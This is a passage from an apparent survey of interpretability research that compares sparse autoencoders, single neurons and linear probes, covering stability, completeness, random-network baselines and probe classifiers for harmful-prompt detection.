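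The completeness test, SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one trained on the same layer. If adding a latent lowers the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the combined SAE counts it twice. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents and found that 657 latents in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents generally lowered the error, so the smaller SAE was incomplete.

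Training larger dictionaries is not a simple fix, because they also combine features that belong apart. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square with two of them, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so a blue square needs only one active latent. The second description is sparser, but it no longer contains colour and shape as separate properties.

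To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, which is an SAE trained on the latent directions of another SAE. Applied to a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, the meta-SAE described each latent with about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The last of these looks like the merger of "short" with S. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

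The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latent directions. Because its training rewards sparsity, its meta-latents may be no more atomic than the latents they describe. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries. Even so, the two tests together undermine the expectation that a dictionary will approach the true list of features as it grows.

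Leask and colleagues argued that SAEs can be useful without being canonical, and advised researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits the task. This is a fair defence of SAEs as tools, because someone who wants to steer a model needs one good direction, even if another dictionary divides the space differently. It supports enumerative safety much less, because checking a list of features for dangerous ones gives little assurance if a different dictionary size would have produced a different list.

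### The same data with different random starts

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested how much an SAE's dictionary depends on its random initialization. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small research model, using the same data in the same order and changing only the initialization. They then paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

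By this standard the two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. The figure was 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given run appeared in none of the others. Shared latents were easier to describe on average, but many unshared ones also had clear meanings. For example, one run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with no close match in the other run. The share of common latents fell as dictionaries grew, which counts against the hope that larger dictionaries will converge. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be read as a list of the features the model uses.

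In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This figure is hard to compare with the earlier 42% because the two come from different models, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

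Deleting some of the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents fired less often, and their descriptions mentioned word fragments far more often. More training reduced their number, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

Although the directions of the unstable latents changed between runs, together they filled much the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space, so they are not simply noise. This can happen when the network uses a plane in which no direction is special. One SAE might cover the plane with latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with latents at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each latent is then at least 60 degrees from every latent in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of at most 0.5, so none of them match even though both SAEs describe the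 same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data in which 20 of 100 features lay in a shared plane. The features outside the plane reappeared almost every time, and those inside it only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledged that this does not prove that every unstable latent in a real model arises this way.

Instability depends partly on the SAE's design. In the GPT-2 experiments, SAEs with the older sparsity penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs. *Position* (2025), which calls on researchers to prioritize consistency, reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched dictionaries for TopK SAEs with suitable design choices. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several runs, kept the most repeatable ones, and built more stable SAEs from them with no apparent loss of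 reconstruction accuracy. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting the dictionaries, as Matryoshka training does, does not guarantee the same latents in every run.

Agreement between runs is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Absorption results from the training loss, so two SAEs could agree perfectly and still have latents that miss the same cases.

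### Networks with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Thomas Heap and colleagues checked whether SAEs find latents that are as readable in a network with random weights as in a trained one. They used Pythia models ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. For each, they trained SAEs on the finished model, on the model before training, and on copies in which they replaced the learned weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed the finished model random vectors in place of its usual token embeddings.

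A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE, then used them to judge whether each latent fired on marked tokens in a text. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, and both were far above the control, which was close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer model.

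One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word or topic is rare. If the input to a layer is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse code z, which an SAE can still find. This also suggests an objection to the test, because a random network does pass on information about its input. An SAE that describes this information has found real structure in the text, even though the network did not learn it.

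Heap and colleagues accepted this possibility, and said that their result does not show that SAEs fail on trained models. They also found a difference that the scores had not captured. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random models they still responded to only one or a few. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although the descriptions could still score well. A good automated score therefore does not prove that a latent reflects something learned, but better tests might still identify learned features.

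### Known features and random dictionaries

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created 3,200 artificial ones, each with a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 features at varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, to match the data.

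When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. In a more realistic version, where some features were thousands of times more common than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. Those three found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones, which could include the ones that matter most for safety.

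Korznikov and colleagues acknowledged that their artificial features fired independently, unlike those in a real network, and argued that more realism would only make the task harder. That is uncertain, because their features pointed in random directions, whereas Elhage and colleagues had found that training arranges features to reduce interference. Random directions also overlap more in the artificial space, which had only 100 dimensions. Two of them typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in magnitude there, compared with 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B.

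Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, similarly criticized common synthetic tests as too small and unrealistic, and built a larger benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. They still defended synthetic tests as a minimum standard, because an SAE that fails on data made from sparse sums of directions is unlikely to work on a real model. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on this benchmark, TopK again did best. Matryoshka, which had nearly eliminated absorption in the spelling test, was the worst at recovering known features. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka.

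Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations and asked how well an SAE scores if it is prevented from learning part of its dictionary. They built three baselines. One had a decoder fixed at random directions, and another had an encoder fixed at random. In the third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Besides reconstruction, they measured how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as the sentiment of a text, and how cleanly the latents can edit one fact. In a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still has its people speak French. For BatchTopK on Gemma 2 2B, the scores were:

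| SAE | Variance explained | Identifying a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on automated descriptions, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that high scores on these measures do not prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They noted that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

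No baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure, and the closest baseline varies by measure, so a quick comparison makes the baselines look closer to the SAE than they are. In 30 comparisons on two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at identifying concepts in 21 and at editing in 20.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name implies. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The decoder can therefore still learn a lot. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with a fully frozen decoder it was 0.55.

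Another objection is that SAEs may represent concepts through groups of latents and should not be judged one latent at a time. Korznikov and colleagues replied that researchers label and steer individual latents, so a dictionary whose latents made sense only in groups would undermine those uses. When they let a classifier use the best five latents, the best baseline's score was still only 3% to 8% lower than the trained SAE's, in relative terms. They described their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs themselves.

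### Finding structure and finding units

The claim that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find features can mean that they find structure that training put into the network or, more strongly, that they find the parts into which the network itself divides its computation. The stable latents of GPT-2 are good evidence for the first claim, because they affect the model's predictions and mostly disappear when its weights are random. Current SAE dictionaries do not support the second claim, because their contents depend on the dictionary's size, the SAE's design and its random initialization.

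True units may exist that SAEs miss. If so, better training objectives should make dictionaries agree across both sizes and runs, and the success of Matryoshka SAEs in reducing absorption gives some reason to try such objectives. But if part of what a network represents lies in planes or larger subspaces with no preferred directions, no list of single directions will be unique, and the natural unit there is the whole subspace. Leask and colleagues were unsure whether canonical units exist. Researchers can also search outside learned dictionaries, and some have gone back to the network's own neurons.

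## Whether single neurons were readable all along

Researchers turned to SAEs because they believed that a network's own neurons were too hard to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, trace this belief to three observations. A single neuron often fires on several unrelated inputs, a concept's representation seems to change from layer to layer, and recalling one fact seems to involve many neurons. Superposition was the leading explanation for the first observation. In July 2024, a contributor to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread recalled that superposition had looked like the field's most important open problem a year earlier.

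Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, the paper that introduced the idea, and now works at the AI startup Goodfire.

### Rereading the old examples

The best-known polysemantic neuron is the one in InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. When Cammarata re-examined the images that activate it, he saw that they shared a V shape. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a pool table's corner and a bullet train's nose also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for a fox's face but not for a dobermann's. These extra cases are better evidence than the V-shape label itself, since anyone can find something that two pictures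 have in common after the fact. A revision of the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The V shape explains why cats and cars share a neuron, but someone who sees only that the neuron fired still can't tell which of them is in the picture.

The other example was the car detector whose signal seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found that circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example. The lack of a later neuron that reads the signal matters more than the V shape, because superposition is a theory of how networks store information, and storing information doesn't help a network that never retrieves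 it.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. He kept the model's size and training data but added newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. The smaller versions did not have more arbitrary mixtures, as they should have if networks combine unrelated things in one neuron when they have too few neurons.

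Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to patterns related to those it already responds to. One language-model neuron at first responded only to the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes another neuron that seemed to respond to an arbitrary mixture of "pr", some Bengali and encoded web addresses. When decoded, the addresses contained "pr" words.

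Polysemantic neurons were never proof of superposition. Bricken and colleagues had shown that ordinary training can favour a neuron with two meanings even in a model without superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* also warns against equating the two.

### Why 1.7% and 90% are different measurements

The essay's most quoted numbers come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable.

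A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many recent language models, a neuron multiplies two readings of its input x, called the gate and the up value:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

The gate controls whether the neuron fires, and the up value can have either sign. With a gate reading of 3 and an up value of 2, the activation is about 5.7, and with an up value of −2 it is about −5.7. With a gate reading of −3 and an up value of 2, it is only about −0.3. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations shift the stream in opposite directions, and quite different texts can produce them.

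Counting poles is more lenient than counting neurons, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative still counts as two poles with one meaning each. If 90% of poles have one meaning and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81% of neurons have one meaning at each pole, and many of those have two meanings in all.

The two figures also come from different models and different tests:

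| Model and year | What researchers counted | Test | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | All 307,200 neurons | A short description by GPT-4 captures over half the variance | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A random sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

The choice of test can change whether a neuron counts as readable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on one token in 1,000, always about the Titanic, and at strength 1 on one token in five, for ships, voyages and steam engines. Anyone who looks at its strong activations will conclude that it has one main function. But because the weak activations are so common, the description "the Titanic" captures only about 37% of the variance in its activations, and the neuron fails the 2023 test.

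The GPT-2 XL figures come closest to a fair comparison because they describe the same model. Sampling error on 500 neurons is about four percentage points, too small to explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. It is unknown how much of the rise comes from better tools and how much from the easier test. Cammarata acknowledges that the Qwen percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing, and he asks readers to treat them as a rough indication.

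### How well descriptions predict a neuron

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more exact tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer's neurons are divided into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to a few experts.

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many of these neurons matter at any one time. The experts that the router chooses for a token contain 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping only the 320 strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00 would rise by about 0.06. In the earlier invented example, a rise three times as large cancelled a tenfold increase in training computation, so on that scale the pruning does about as much harm as halving the training computation. Using OpenAI's largest dictionary at a single layer of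 GPT-4 did more damage. The comparison favors neurons, however, because the pruned model keeps the exact values of the surviving activations, whereas an SAE has to rebuild them. Pruning also shows only how few activations a model needs, and a neuron that rarely fires strongly could still be impossible to understand.

To find out what the neurons do, the team traced which earlier neurons drove each firing and which later ones it affected. They grouped firings with similar circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

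AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Using only a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is easy because most random text is unrelated to the description. A harder test used the description to simulate how strongly the neuron fires on each token. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and in the range where neurons fire strongly, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This result comes closest to the standard set by *Zoom In*, because the agents were predicting how neurons would respond to text nobody had yet seen.

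Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons are meaningful units of computation, though they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. They also find that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are in the top or bottom 3%, which is where descriptions of them work best.

### Neurons compared with sparse autoencoders

Even if single neurons are readable, SAEs would still be justified if their latents were much better units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by tracing circuits made of neurons and circuits made of SAE latents. The criteria were how few parts each circuit needed and how faithfully it reproduced the model's behaviour. Neurons did as well as latents on both.

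Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because they used a poor baseline. Researchers compared SAEs with the outputs of an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that contains the neurons, instead of with the neurons' activations. Each number in the output is a weighted sum over all the neurons in the MLP, so it mixes signals that were separate in the individual neurons.

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic judged by its inputs, but it adds the word "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same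 meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact mostly stand for related concepts. These results weaken all three of the original reasons for giving up on neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) then tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

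### Objections

Some people at OpenAI greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic moment. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thought the essay defined a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. Recursive generalization is open to this objection. The path from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense as a history of the neuron, but very few neurons would fail the test if any chain of associations counted as one job.

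Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might take part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. This is close to Segerie's old objection to enumerative safety, which still applies if single neurons are readable. Weak activations make the problem worse because descriptions are least reliable for them. Removing them has little effect on average, but an average over ordinary text could hide a rare behaviour that depends on them.

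Another reply, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), tested whether the pruning result holds for other models. It measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers), the share fell as models grew. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. That number rose sixfold in the Qwen3 family and only 1.4-fold in the Granite family.

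Labelling that many neurons is the easier task. The Gemma 3 figures imply about 1.3 million neurons in the largest model, compared with more than 30 million latents in the first Gemma Scope release. Following 286,000 of them through the computation of a single token is much harder, and if the trend continues, it will get harder with every larger model. A circuit for one behaviour may need far fewer neurons, as Arora and colleagues found, so the 286,000 figure is closer to the number needed to explain everything the model does on that token. The study's title also claims more than its measurements can support. Cammarata's 90% is about meaning, which inneratom-ai has yet to test.

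The study did find a possible weakness in the companion paper's choice of model. Tigges and colleagues did not prune one expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, though this may not apply to the model that Goodfire used. *The Expert Strikes Back* likewise finds that the sparsity of mixture-of-experts models pushes neurons towards single meanings. Cammarata reports that dense models look about as clean, but the companion paper's precise results come from one mixture-of-experts model.

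The choice of text matters too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asked for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. People want interpretability most for situations developers did not foresee, and a description that works on ordinary text may fail there.

### Correction or detour

If neurons were readable all along, researchers may have spent years on SAEs for nothing. The strongest evidence for this view is how little work some of the missing checks required. Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the V shape in about five seconds, after thousands of hours spent studying the model. Nobody had confirmed that later neurons read the car signal from the dog neurons. Researchers who already had SAEs and a model's activations could have used the right neuron baseline in 2024.

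On the other hand, the OpenAI project had tried to read every neuron in GPT-2 XL in 2023 and made almost no progress with the tools of the time. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability and the median latent scored 12. Both models were small or old, and according to Cammarata, such networks have broader neurons that are harder to recognise. The agents that now run experiments on neurons did not yet exist. Direct study would probably have progressed slowly in 2023, but it would have taken only a small part of the field's effort to keep the question open.

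Much of the SAE work also studied parts of the network other than neurons. Anthropic trained its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet on the residual stream, whose individual numbers are not neurons and have no activation function of their own. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects the kind of compression superposition describes in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that saving space matters far more in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, the superposition hypothesis was wrong about neurons, which originally inspired it, but methods for separating overlapping directions are still useful elsewhere.

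The SAE results of 2024 and 2025 cast doubt on the claim that networks have natural parts, because the dictionaries changed with their size and random initialization. That instability now looks more like a property of SAEs than of networks, since neurons are fixed once a model has been trained, and new evidence shows that their descriptions predict a good deal of what they do. This supports what *Zoom In* said about neurons in 2020, before the field set that view aside.

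The evidence gives less support to Olah's 2023 plan to solve superposition first and build everything else on the solution. For language models, the plan's premise rested on toy networks and a few image-model examples that researchers had not checked thoroughly. A young science can survive such a mistake, and it counts in the field's favour that one of the people who made it also corrected it. But the correction came six years after *Zoom In*, and by then three large companies had built their main interpretability tools on the premise.

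## Detecting known concepts: sparse autoencoders against linear probes

An SAE dictionary could be useful even if its latents are not the model's real units. One way to test its usefulness is to choose a concept that people can label, build a detector for it from latents, and compare that detector with a linear probe trained on the same examples. Researchers made this comparison repeatedly from 2024 onwards, and the linear probe usually performed better. This surprised many of them, including people who had built SAEs.

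### Why researchers expected SAEs to win

An SAE probe is a classifier that reads latents instead of raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, built theirs in two steps. For each latent i, they measured how much its average value differed between the two classes:

Δᵢ = |mean of fᵢ over positive examples − mean of fᵢ over negative examples|

The researchers kept the k latents with the largest differences, usually 16 or 128 of them, and fitted logistic regression, the same formula the linear probe uses, to those k values. With k = 1, the probe is one latent and a threshold. A linear probe on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, has about 3,500 weights.

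Researchers hoped that SAE probes would beat linear probes on data unlike the training examples. Few expected them to win on similar data, because an SAE discards some information and a linear probe can pick the best direction for the task. But training sets usually contain accidental correlations. Suppose some harmless prompts are questions but all the harmful ones are instructions. A linear probe can lower its loss by counting question marks as evidence of harmlessness, and it may then miss a harmful question. A probe restricted to a few clean latents, say for danger and violence, should be less able to learn such correlations.

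Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the same argument in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025). They wanted SAEs to eventually help with problems such as detecting a deceptive model, and reasoned that if this was realistic, SAEs should already make it possible to do something new.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question about a text. The questions ranged from easy ones, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, to hard ones, such as whether a newspaper printed a headline on its front page. They used Gemma 2 9B with the Gemma Scope SAEs and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. The probes read the activation at the last token of each text.

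They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Counting how often each method wins can mislead, because someone with a real problem doesn't know beforehand which method will win. The team therefore simulated that choice. They trained five kinds of classifier on raw activations, chose the one that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. Then they added SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. They called this the "quiver of arrows" test, because it measures whether adding a method (an arrow) improves the results from the whole set (the quiver).

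With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little from SAEs here, so they also tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they changed | Result, averaged over datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | SAE probes added nothing |
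| Imbalanced classes | Positives made up 5% to 95% of examples | SAE probes added nothing |
| Noisy labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | Linear probe did better |
| Shifted data | Eight tasks with altered test texts, such as translations | Linear probe did better |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resemble the test data, so the team could not use them to choose a method and instead compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the other conditions, the procedure chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets based on their validation results, but choosing them did not raise the test scores.

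In one of the shifted tasks, a latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. When the team translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase. The description was readable, but it did not indicate that the latent would miss the translated phrase.

The team also asked a language model to rank latents by relevance, and dropped those that seemed to reflect accidents of the training data. This raised the AUC on two shifted tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered it. They then compared eight SAE designs published in 2023 and 2024. Several of the newer designs had clearly improved on the standard measures of reconstruction, but newer designs did only slightly better in this comparison, and the trend was not statistically significant.

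Kantamneni and Engels had earlier reported more hopeful results on over 60 datasets, in a post first titled *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!* SAE probes won 27% of the comparisons with scarce data, and 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. When the training labels were very noisy, they won more than 60%. But SAE probes also lost by their largest margins when training sets were small, so winning often did not make them a good choice. The advantage disappeared on the larger collection of datasets, with a selection procedure that used only information a practitioner would have. The two researchers added a note to the original post that their results had become "substantially more negative".

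### Harmful intent

Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether a user was asking the chat version of Gemma 2 9B for something harmful, a task that matters directly for safety. A prompt counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to comply. The team had 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from other sources. The out-of-distribution examples included jailbreaks absent from the training set and harmless requests that models often refuse by mistake. They also included prompts that a classifier would get wrong if it relied only on alarming vocabulary, because the user quoted a harmful request but asked for something innocent, such as synonyms for its key words.

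The linear probe's AUC was 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution ones. A single Gemma Scope latent could not fit the training set. Probes with about 20 latents did nearly as well as the linear probe on the training and validation examples but distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution ones, where the team had predicted that a sparse probe would have the advantage.

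The team suspected that the SAEs lacked chat-specific features, because Google DeepMind had trained them on ordinary text and not on the model's conversations. Fine-tuning the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chat data alone did no better, and neither did adding the probe's training prompts to the fine-tuning data.

To test whether the SAE had lost information that the task needed, the team also trained a linear probe on the reconstruction x̂ instead of the activation x. This probe can use any direction, so a restriction to a few latents cannot explain its lower scores. It scored 0.0018 below the original probe on familiar test data and 0.048 below it on the new data. With the fine-tuned SAE, the gap on the new data was 0.039. The information the SAE discards therefore matters little for prompts like those in the training set, but matters more for unfamiliar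 ones.

The DeepMind task had a weakness as a test of SAEs, because the linear probe scored 0.999 and left almost no room for improvement. Lack of room does not explain the result on the 113 datasets, many of which were hard for every method. But the two studies are not fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both. Rajamanoharan had also helped to build Gemma Scope, so the teams were probably not biased against SAEs.

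Fomin (2026) ran a more independent check in *When Benchmarks Lie*, training classifiers to detect malicious prompts in a collection of 18 datasets. On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe scored 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets. When Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time for testing, the linear probe's score fell to 0.912. That left room for the SAE probe to do better, but it scored 0.838. The two probes used different layers, but a linear probe on the SAE's layer was about as accurate as one on the other layer.

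### Studies that favoured SAEs

Some earlier and later results were better for SAEs. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, in work they described as preliminary (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, 2024). SAE classifiers trained on synthetic prompts matched or slightly outperformed raw-activation classifiers on synthetic test sets. The raw-activation classifiers did slightly better on a set of human prompts.

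The clearest gain for SAEs came on prompts translated into other languages or encodings, where the SAE classifier scored 0.96 and the raw one 0.90. The "living room" latent showed the opposite pattern. The SAEs' training text may explain part of the difference. Kantamneni and Engels noted that the Gemma SAEs were trained mainly on English, while the Anthropic team added extra biology text to its SAEs' training data. The Anthropic result also comes from a single dataset.

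The studies also differed in how they combined information from different tokens. Bricken and colleagues used max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, so that a dangerous phrase near the beginning still counts at the end. They pooled the raw activations the same way, which makes a weak baseline because a single number in the residual stream has no meaning of its own. Taking the maximum of each number separately mixes numbers from different tokens, and the result may not resemble any activation the model produced.

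Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a baseline that learns which tokens matter. This attention probe computes

score = Σₜ aₜ(v·xₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·xₜ) ÷ Σₛ exp(q·xₛ),

where xₜ is the activation at token t. Training sets both q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, the direction to look for. On 60 of the datasets, max-pooling raised the share that SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6% when the baselines read only the last token. Adding attention probes to the baselines cut it to 8.7%.

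*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports a larger benefit from SAEs. Tillman and Mossing used a version of ChatGPT-4o and an SAE with about half a million latents. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat last-token linear probes at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. The SAE probes did worse at judging film reviews from few examples, and they generalised worse than linear probes in two of the four cases where the test data differed from the training data.

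Tillman and Mossing appended a question to the text, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a linear probe on the last token of the combined prompt. This probe needed fewer labelled examples than the SAE method and generalised better, but it requires the model to process the text again. They recommended it when the extra computation is acceptable, and SAE probes when it is not. They did not compare SAEs with attention probes.

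The strongest evidence for SAEs came from a commercial project. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes detectors for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. For privacy reasons, the team trained the detectors only on synthetic messages, then tested them on real ones. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, which found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, including attention probes that the team had tuned extensively.

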